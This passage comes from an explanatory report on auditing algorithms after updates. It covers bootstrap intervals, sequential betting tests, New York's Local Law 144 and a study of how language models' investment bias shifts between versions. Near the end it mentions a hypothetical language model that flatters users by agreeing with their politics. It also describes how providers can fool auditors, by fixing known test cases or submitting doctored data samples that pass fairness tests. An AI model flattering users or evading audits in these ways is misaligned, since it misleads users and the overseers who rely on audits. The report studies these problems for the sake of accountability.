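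Reflection is used because resampling tends to repeat the original error. If most resampled values of *D* are below the estimate, the estimate is probably below the true value.

Ceross and Zhu compared these methods on 2,000 simulated audits of true-positive rates, 100 for each of twenty update histories. Each audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. An audit counted as conclusive if its interval contained only increases of more than 0.5 points, only reductions of more than 0.5 points, or only changes within that margin. In the invented example above, the percentile interval would be inconclusive and the basic interval would show an increase. The last row of the table gives results for a variant that draws smaller samples.

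| Interval | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Wrong, as share of conclusive | Intervals containing the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% | 92.20% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% | 84.55% |
| Basic, smaller samples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% | 78.55% |

The percentile and basic intervals used the same people, estimates and resampled values, and had the same width. But the basic method produced almost five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile method, and fourteen times as many wrong ones. Of its 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that updating had reduced the gap, when it had not done so by the required margin. A provider that could pick the method after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding one that suited it.

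Neither method is always better. In the example where +5 looks like +3.05, percentile intervals contained the true value in only 12% of audits and basic intervals in 69%. Ceross and Zhu also tried a cautious method whose intervals are guaranteed, under the paper's sampling assumptions, to contain the true value at least 95% of the time. In the three artificial cases they describe in most detail, it was inconclusive in all 2,000 audits.

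The simulated models were all logistic regressions, so the error rates may differ for other kinds of model. But the percentile method left 96% of the simulated audits inconclusive even with 12,500 people in each, and many real audits include fewer. An inconclusive result from this method is not evidence that an update was harmless.

### Monitoring without false alarms

An auditor who repeats an ordinary test every month will eventually get a false alarm. At 5% significance with fresh data each time, a fair system has a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. She can demand stronger evidence each month, but then real gaps take longer to find.

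Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the series of tests with one continuous bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the lender rejects people in group B more often than people in group A. Each round uses one new decision from each group, with 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and multiplies her money by

1 + λ × (decision for B − decision for A)

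She has to choose the stake λ before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 0.5, her money grows by half if the lender rejects only the applicant from B, shrinks by half if it rejects only the one from A, and stays the same if it treats both the same. Eight wins in a row would turn her $1 into $25.63.

If the lender rejects both groups equally often, wins and losses are equally likely and the auditor can't expect to make money, whatever stake she chooses. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5% chance that her total *ever* reaches $20. She can therefore check the total after every round and report a gap as soon as the total reaches $20, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

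At its original cut-off, the lender in the running example rejected 40% of group B and 20% of group A. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler would need about 65 rounds on average to reach $20. If the rejection rates were near 50% and differed by 5 points, it would take about 1,200 rounds even with the best possible stake. The real method takes longer because it has to find a good stake as it goes. It can bet on either group, so the auditor does not need to know in advance which one is worse off.

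The lender already had a 20-point gap, so this test would raise an alarm even without an update. Chugg and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates a gap up to a chosen size by subtracting that size from the difference in each round. With the tolerance set at 20 points, the test should eventually detect a change like the lender's lower cut-off, which widened the gap in rejections to 30 points.

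In one experiment with census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test kept false alarms within its guaranteed limit and detected the change sooner than ordinary tests corrected for repetition. Uncorrected tests gave far too many false alarms. But the betting test reacts to any widening of the gap, so the auditor still needs the old version to tell whether an update or drift caused it.

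Xu (2026) shows in *Which Loans, Not How Many* that a lender could monitor both versions continuously. He tracked how well the scores of two mortgage models, one retrained every January and one frozen in 2015, predicted which borrowers would repay early. In April 2018, one of his tests signalled that the frozen model's scores had become less closely related to early repayment. He did not compare groups of borrowers.

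Gaps near the permitted limit are hard to judge even with this kind of monitoring. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) set a limit of 5 points and allowed up to 4,000 queries. An auditor who saw only decisions needed 2,349 queries on average for one model whose true gap in positive decisions was 9.2 points. An auditor who saw the model's raw scores needed 708, but this audit tested for a gap in scores rather than decisions. Two models had gaps in true-positive rates of 7.5 and 8.2 points, both over the limit, but 80% and 70% of their decision-only audits, respectively, ended without a verdict. Unlike Chugg and colleagues' method, this one does not guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms.

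### Can an audit cover versions that don't exist yet?

Monitoring can detect a harmful update only after it has affected people. Some theorists have therefore asked whether an audit could remain valid for later versions.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that passes an audit and then changes its model but keeps its answers on the audited cases the same. The audit estimates the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share that gets a positive decision. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if this estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to in this way. The auditor does not know the model but knows its family, for example all linear models.

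A random sample may not be enough. Suppose group B has 200 members and the auditor checks 100 of them. If the family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, the company can treat the other 100 however it likes and move the gap by as much as 50 percentage points without changing any audited decision.

With a less flexible family, a few well-chosen queries can be enough. If the auditor knows that the lender rejects everyone above a fixed cut-off on a known score from 0 to 100, she can find the cut-off to within one point with seven queries, halving the range each time. Any later cut-off that gives the same seven answers must lie in the same one-point range, so the gap can change very little.

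*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much the gap between groups could still change after a limited audit of a very flexible model. In the running example, with 100 applicants in each group, a lender could create the widest possible gap by accepting the 20 people it now rejects in A and rejecting the 60 it now accepts in B. If the auditor had fixed the answers for 40 of these 80 people, the lender could still change the other 40 and widen the gap by 40 points. Few lenders would want to do this, so the figure measures what the audit can't rule out and isn't a forecast.

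Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's condition is too strict. If the auditor has chosen her cases well, a company that must reproduce all the old answers can barely change its model, which rules out useful updates along with harmful ones. They propose certifying a set of permitted updates instead. The company announces which family of models its next version will come from, such as random forests. Using a sample of people and the current model's decisions about them, the auditor looks for models in that family whose gap is within a small tolerance of the current model's. The company may then switch to any of these models, even if many individual decisions change.

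Ajarra and Basu distinguish two versions of this task. In weak auditing, the auditor only has to find one suitable model and estimate its gap. In strong auditing, she has to find all the suitable models and exclude any whose gap is too different. Both kinds of audit have to succeed with high probability.

Both are possible if the family contains a finite number of models. The required sample grows slowly with the number of models. By the formula for weak auditing, with a 5% chance of failure, going from a thousand models to a million raises the required sample by less than 60%.

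Most families are infinite, because a weight in a model can take any value. Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing of an infinite family is possible exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The SP dimension measures how many patterns of treatment across the two groups the family can produce. It is never larger than the VC dimension, an older measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the family can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For linear models with two inputs, it is three.

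If the VC dimension is infinite, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible. However many people the auditor checks, the algorithms in the family can classify some larger set of people in every possible way, so a finite sample never determines how an algorithm in the family treats everyone else.

Ajarra and Basu note that models used in practice have a finite number of parameters and therefore a finite dimension, so this result does not rule out auditing them. The more likely obstacle is sample size, which must grow at least in proportion to the SP dimension and could be enormous for a large neural network. Strong auditing is harder still. For infinite families, Ajarra and Basu settle for drawing models at random and estimating what share would qualify. In a test with 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on student grade data.

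Such a certificate also doesn't guarantee that error rates stay the same or that the same group remains worse off. The lender could keep its 20-point gap by choosing 20 people from group A and 40 from group B at random and rejecting them. The false-positive rate would rise from 11% to 20% in A and from 25% to 40% in B. Because Ajarra and Basu measure the absolute gap, the lender could also swap how it treats the two groups and still comply. Their *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed gap instead, so the auditor can see which group is worse off.

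### Old versions, outcomes and group membership

The methods differ in what an auditor must obtain from the provider and the lender:

| Method | Old version | Outcomes | Group membership | Also needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old and new versions on the same people | Yes, able to score new cases | For true- and false-positive rates | Yes | Cases the provider has not used |
| Betting | No | For true- and false-positive rates | Yes | A steady supply of decisions |
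| Manipulation-proof audit | No | No | Yes | The family the model comes from |
| Certified set of updates | Only its decisions on a sample | No | Yes | The family of permitted updates |

Every method requires data on group membership, which lenders often lack. US rules have long barred most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants about their race, so auditors may have to guess it from names and addresses. If 10% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, and the errors are random, a true gap of 5 points will be measured as 4. The auditor then needs about 2,450 cases per group to detect the gap, instead of 1,570.

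*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that statistical parity can be measured without knowing true outcomes. On the day of an update, an auditor can therefore compare the share of each group that the old and new versions reject. To compare error rates, she may have to wait a year or more for borrowers to repay or default, and she will still lack outcomes for most of the applicants the lender rejected.

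The old version is easiest to get while it is still running. Epic's original sepsis model was still running when Wong and colleagues tested the revised one. If a lender's provider has already deleted the old version, the lender can sometimes use that version's stored scores instead. It has the new version score past applicants whose outcomes it now knows and compares the two sets of scores. But if the provider trained the new version on those loans, that version will look more accurate than it is, possibly by different amounts for each group.

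## How long an audit result stays true

Even a careful audit describes only one version of an algorithm on one date, so a law that requires audits has to set how long people may rely on the result. New York City allows a year for hiring software. That is reasonable only if the way the software treats applicants changes little over that year.

### What New York's auditors calculate

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The tool's vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for it.

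The auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the rate for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result, though anti-discrimination laws still apply.

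When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's measures, argues that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers. Before an update these are ten men and ten women, and afterwards they are 18 men and two women. If 50 of each sex score above the median both before and after the update, the impact ratio is 1.00 both times. The audit result would still be correct, but it would not reflect the fall in a woman's chance of an interview from 10% to 2%.

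The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also publish the date it began using the tool, but the rules do not require a version number. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

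### No rule for changes during the year

Neither the law nor the city's rules cover a tool that changes between audits. A vendor can retrain its model the day after an audit, and the employer can apparently keep relying on that audit for the rest of the year. A lawyer might argue that a heavily altered tool is no longer the one the auditor tested, but the rules do not define when that happens.

Even a new audit may describe an old version of the tool. The auditor normally has to use records of how the tool has treated real applicants, and the City of New York sets no limit on the age of those records. In one of the city's examples, an employer has three years of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied each month. For the first 30 months, the tool selected half of each group. The vendor then updated it, and for the last six months it selected 50% of the men and 35% of the women. Over the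 three years, the tool selected 50% of men and 47.5% of women, so the auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.95, even though the ratio for the current version is 0.70.

### What employers published

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the first 16 months of enforcement, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

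This does not prove that most of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it uses a tool in any of these ways. Wright and colleagues, in an earlier search, called the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover.

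Employers did not reliably renew their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, which would have ended their duty to audit it. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, which would give those employers a new audit date without new evidence.

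Comparing one year's report with the next was hard even when both existed. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the previous one, so the researchers had to save their own copies. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the tool. The date of first use, which the law requires, was missing from 86% of the audits.

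Many audit results were doubtful from the start. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers recalculated each impact ratio on the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% on the milder assumption that people with missing data resembled the others. Auditors could use test data when employers had too few records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results did not describe the tool even when they were new.

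### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DCWP mostly waited for complaints, yet 75% of the test complaints that the staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached DCWP.

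Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, conducts such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits, as the one-year limit requires, or record when the audits had taken place. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including monitoring the annual deadline, and one in part. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

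DCWP has testified that it is not an expert on artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city gave it no new resources for the law. But WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement, because DCWP now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement should catch employers whose audits have expired, but it would do little about tools that have changed since a recent audit, because the law does not forbid using them.

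### One model name, a year apart

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of a language model is still accurate a year later. Facchini prompted each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short start-up pitch and answer whether it would invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder changed. Facchini varied the founder using 36 names, which signalled sex and one of six origins, and six universities. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

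This gave 216 different founders, and Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 calls. The study had three waves:

| Wave | Models | Pitches | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The total was 248,400 calls over 13 months, to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

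Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. The date in its name identifies a fixed version. The prompts in the two waves were identical, character for character. The table shows some of the effects on the amount invested, measured as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

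| Effect on amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name instead of white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China instead of the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Facchini measured nine such effects, tested them as a group, and found that they had changed (p = 0.005). Shifts this large would be rare if the model had stayed the same.

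The evidence for any particular effect is weaker. The French result rests on six names, each of which appeared in 150 calls per run, so a change in how the model treated one or two of them would look like a change towards French founders in general. Facchini therefore also ran tests that count names instead of calls. Testing nine effects makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so Facchini applied a correction that required the smallest p-value to be below about 0.006. It was 0.015, for French names, so no single effect passed. The joint evidence is probably weaker than its p-value of 0.005 suggests, because the standard formula used to calculate it can be too optimistic with only 36 names.

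How much of a 2025 audit was still true in 2026 depends on what the auditor had concluded. A finding that the model favoured founders from elite universities, and slightly favoured women, would still have been right. Facchini's tests rule out a change as large as 0.20 in either effect. However, a finding that the model preferred French names to white American ones would probably have been wrong by then.

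The records from 2025 are also incomplete. In the first wave, Facchini's software did not store which model answered each call. For three of the models, the providers' bills roughly match the number of words sent, but OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered in 2025 is the code that made the calls. The answers also cannot show whether OpenAI altered the model itself or something around it, such as a filter or the hardware. Dated versions can be stable for a while. Chauvin and colleagues' more sensitive test detected no change in a dated version of GPT-4o over about half a year.

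Other models changed faster. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name, and this increase did survive the strict correction. The share of its answers that named exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. The elite premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.27 in the first half of a single run and 0.42 in the second, though this may be chance. Facchini repeated each run only once, so nobody knows how much these models vary when the provider has changed nothing. If they vary this much without a change, an auditor who tests on only one day will get an unreliable figure, however soon she repeats the audit.

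### What replaced the original models

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, for every provider and in every wave. In the October wave, which added pitches from five other industries, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, since an elite degree might predict success. The premium was convenient to track because it is large and common to many models.

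Its size and form changed when providers replaced their models.

| Original model | What happened to it | Successor tested | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13,000 → 25,000 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,000 → 21,000 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
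| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,000 → 75,000 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large (2411) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | Mistral Large (2512) | 24,000 → 20,000 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The two measures can change in opposite directions. Mistral's new model gave elite founders a slightly smaller advantage in euros, but *d* more than doubled because the amounts varied much less overall. An auditor who reported only the advantage in euros would have reached a different conclusion from one who reported only *d*.

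DeepSeek's premium for elite founders shifted mostly from how much it gave them to whether it funded them. The old model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. The new model funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. If a regulator had required auditors to report the gap in average amounts among funded founders, the new model would have looked like a big improvement.

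Across all nine effects combined, every successor differed significantly from its original. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. The OpenAI comparison best isolates the effect of the replacement, because Facchini tested both models on the same day. For the other three providers, a year passed between the two tests, so some of the difference could have arisen before the replacement.

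The study covers venture capital and uses one form of prompt, and Facchini formed most of the hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two waves. Hiring tools may add their own rules and training to a language model, or not use one at all. But a vendor that had built a hiring tool on any of these four models would have had to replace the model, or would soon have to, no matter when the tool was last audited.

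### Notice periods and contracts

Facchini also collected 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI to see what warning these companies promise before changing or removing a model.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documents | Notice actually given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large (2411) |
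| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Had not announced a retirement date for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days if it redirects requests to another model | Unclear for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. No company promises a full year's notice, so a company can withdraw a model before its annual audit expires.

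These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them let the company change or end the service. Google's terms let it discontinue an interface at any time without liability. These are the standard public terms, and a large customer may have negotiated better ones. One person sorted the passages with help from a language model, so a second reader might classify some of them differently.

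Many providers also offer aliases, general names that they point at newer models from time to time. Mistral warns that a change may affect users of an alias without notice. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* compares evaluating an alias to using a scientific instrument that someone else can replace. The usual advice is to use a fixed version where there is one, but this has limits. Anthropic's promise to keep a fixed version unchanged, for example, does not cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it brought back its model Fable 5 with the same parameters but a new safety filter.

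A version-specific model name can also become an alias for another version. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses did not show it. Facchini had tested 3.7 Flash 24 days before the switch and found an elite premium of 0.41. A test of 3.8 Flash ten days after the switch found a premium of 0.61.

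An employer may not receive this information, because OpenAI or Google notifies its own customer, the vendor of the hiring tool, and Local Law 144 does not require the vendor to tell the employer.

### Re-auditing after a change or after a year

The main advantage of a fixed interval is that it is easy to enforce. An official needs only the date of the last audit, and does not have to trust the vendor to report changes or decide which ones matter. DCWP gained little from this while it was not checking the dates. Annual audits can also reveal that the mix of applicants has changed while the tool has stayed the same.

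The drawback is that the system can change between audits. If changes arrive at random at the rates from Chauvin and colleagues' two monitoring trials (0.86 and 2.4 per endpoint per year), the chance of at least one within a year of an audit is 58% at the lower rate and 91% at the higher one. To keep that chance below 5%, an employer would need a new audit every 22 days at the lower rate or every eight days at the higher one. Most of these endpoints were not part of hiring tools, and many of the changes might not have altered any hiring decision. Still, auditing often enough to make a change unlikely would be impractical, since a proper comparison of groups can take thousands of cases.

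Facchini proposes that auditors test whole classes of models, that providers label every response with the model version that produced it, and that a change in the model trigger a new audit.

Testing a class, such as all of a provider's successive models, makes sense for a bias the models share. In Facchini's data, such an audit would have correctly predicted that the next model would favour elite founders. It would have predicted the size of that bias poorly, because *d* ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 between runs. It would also have missed GPT-4.1's apparent preference for French names, which was gone a year later. A vendor that trains a model on its own hiring records may have no comparable models to include in a class.

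A version stamp is easy to add, and a truthful one would have exposed Google's redirect on the first day. It would not have exposed the shift in Claude's answers, since the responses in September and October carried the same model name. A more detailed stamp can flag too many changes. Facchini advises companies to treat a changed system fingerprint as a reason for a new audit, but Ristea and Mavroudis received new fingerprints from OpenAI so often that this could mean about two audits a day.

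A re-audit rule needs a threshold for which changes require a new audit, and whoever chooses it has a stake in the choice. If every reported change triggers an audit, the vendor has a reason to call its changes minor or to delay an update that would make the tool fairer. An employer can partly protect itself by regularly running cheap queries to detect changes and by measuring how many decisions an update would alter.

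The threshold should also depend on how close the last result was to the limit. TAIRC, a non-profit research group, argues that no single schedule suits every test, and that the need to retest depends on what people use the result to claim. In the example in the city's rules, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. An update would have to reject another 102 women to bring that ratio below 0.8, if nothing changed for men. For Black applicants, whose ratio is 0.84, rejecting nine more people out of 390 would be enough. An update that altered 3% of decisions could therefore push the ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 while the ratio for women stayed above it.

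A vendor cannot supply records of real use for a version it has just released, but an auditor can run last year's applicants through it the same day, because calculating impact ratios doesn't require data on outcomes. New York's rules would probably class the results as test data, which an employer may use only when it has too few real records. The rules could instead require this test after every significant update and limit the annual audit to records from the current version. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each published audit state the tool's version number and the period its data cover, which would let outsiders check whether the records came from the current version.

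A law can combine an annual deadline with a trigger, as Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have. Illinois has drafted rules that also combine the two, but they require notice instead of an audit. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers would have to notify their staff every year and again within 30 days of adopting a new or "substantially updated" system. The state postponed its hearing on the draft and, as of June 2026, had not set a new date.

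## What access beyond queries reveals

When a vendor tells an employer that an update to its hiring tool is minor, an auditor with black-box access can check only whether the tool's answers have changed. To learn how the vendor tested the update, what happened to real applicants afterwards, or why the answers changed, she needs records, data or code that the vendor and the employer hold.

### Six kinds of access

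At the lender in the running example, these would be:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds after an update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Scores for invented applicants or old applications | Whether scores changed, and for what kinds of applicant |
| Documentation and test records | The list of inputs, the changelog and the provider's own test results | What the provider meant to change, and how many cases it tested |
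| Decision logs | Each real applicant's data, score and decision, and later whether she repaid | How the lender treated people before and after the change |
| Training data | The past loans from which the model learned | Which people the new version has learned little about |
| Code and parameters | The software and the numbers it learned | How the new version calculates a score, including in situations nobody tested |
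| Earlier versions | A copy of the old model that still runs | What the update did, as distinct from a change in the applicants |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) divide access differently in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In their scheme, white-box access covers the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, and includes permission to fine-tune it. Source code, documentation, training data and the provider's test results count as "outside-the-box" access, because they describe how the company built and uses the model. Grey-box access covers the many degrees between black-box and white-box. Access to the log-probabilities that some language-model APIs return is close to black-box access, because it shows how probable the most likely answers were but not how the model calculated those probabilities.

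An auditor with more access can still miss bias by using the wrong test. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers. In the simulation, 63% of one gender applied and 23% of the other, and gender also affected how much experience people had. One of their models used only experience to predict who would get an interview. Auditors often chart how a model's output varies with each of its inputs, but gender was not an input to this model, so an auditor who relied on such a chart could miss that the model favoured one gender through experience. Comparing interview rates by gender might reveal this, but only among people who applied. Decision logs also leave out anyone the process deterred from applying.

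### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for an audit. An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but she can't rule out others because she can't try every input. A provider that knows her test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. She can also examine what information the model carries internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, she can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. If she finds that its intermediate calculations contain no information about whether a user claimed to be conservative or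 liberal, she has much better evidence that it won't.

Much of the evidence on white-box methods comes from image and language models. These methods add less for a simple credit score. If a logistic regression returns exact probabilities, an auditor can work out every weight from a few queries, so receiving the parameters adds nothing to the auditor's knowledge of how the model calculates the score.

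Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. This access shows what the system does, whereas a document may only describe what its maker intended. It reveals little of what the provider keeps secret, and it is cheap enough for continual checks. It also suits systems that change, because an auditor can run the same test even after the provider has rebuilt the model in a completely different way, while a white-box test may need rewriting each time.

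Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is sometimes too little, because an auditor can't learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide what else the auditor needs, Cen and Alur propose stating the question as a statistical test, with a presumption that one side must disprove and a permitted error rate, and then asking what evidence the test requires. Casper and colleagues similarly want more access for audits that promise more scrutiny, so the two groups disagree mainly about the starting point.

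Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, disagrees more sharply. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she answers Casper and colleagues point by point. She uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people, so she does not have to guess which inputs would be revealing. She also does not need to know which part of a system is at fault, because she thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the repair to engineers. She argues that an auditor whom the company also paid to make repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reaches its decisions.

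One of her examples is an algorithm from the health company Optum, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers compared its scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They could see this without the model's parameters, but to explain it they had to know that the model was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. O'Neil would say that the auditor's job ended once the gap was found, but a hospital that knew only about the gap could have retrained the model on newer cost data and kept the problem.

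Part of the disagreement is over what "black-box auditing" means. O'Neil uses the term for audits that rely on decision logs, often with the backing of a regulator who can demand them. An auditor who can only send queries has much less information. Logs are also less useful for checking an update, because a newly released version has none yet, a problem O'Neil doesn't discuss. The auditor can run old applicants through the new version, but this also requires query access, and the logs will lack outcomes for people whom the old version rejected.

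O'Neil's method also depends on honest logs. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) criticize audit research for mostly assuming that providers are truthful, even though Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. They cite a proof that a company can give an auditor a doctored sample of its data that passes a fairness test, and that she cannot tell this sample from a genuine one even if she knows what the company's data look like overall.

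Every fact an auditor takes from the provider, such as the type of model it uses, makes her test more efficient but gives the provider another thing to lie about. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore want auditors to assume as little as possible and to have legal powers to check the rest, for example on the company's own servers. This seems right for updates in particular, because an auditor who accepts a changelog without testing anything learns only what the provider chose to write.

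### A function missing from the published method

New York City's DNA laboratory shows what can happen when outsiders are not allowed to check a change to an algorithm. Staff at the laboratory, which is part of the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, created the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse mixtures of DNA from two or three people, such as those on a gun that several people have handled. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases.

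FST examines 15 places in the genome, called loci. Each person has two variants at every locus, one from each parent. For each locus the program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated stranger did. It then multiplies them:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₅

A result above 1 is evidence that the defendant contributed, and a result below 1 is evidence that he did not. The laboratory described 1 to 10 as "limited" support for his having contributed, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

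The state's Commission on Forensic Science approved FST based on a study of 439 mixtures with known contributors. The laboratory began using it in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately because staff had found a mathematical problem that could skew results. They had parts of the program rewritten and resumed casework that summer. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs this history from public-records requests and court papers.

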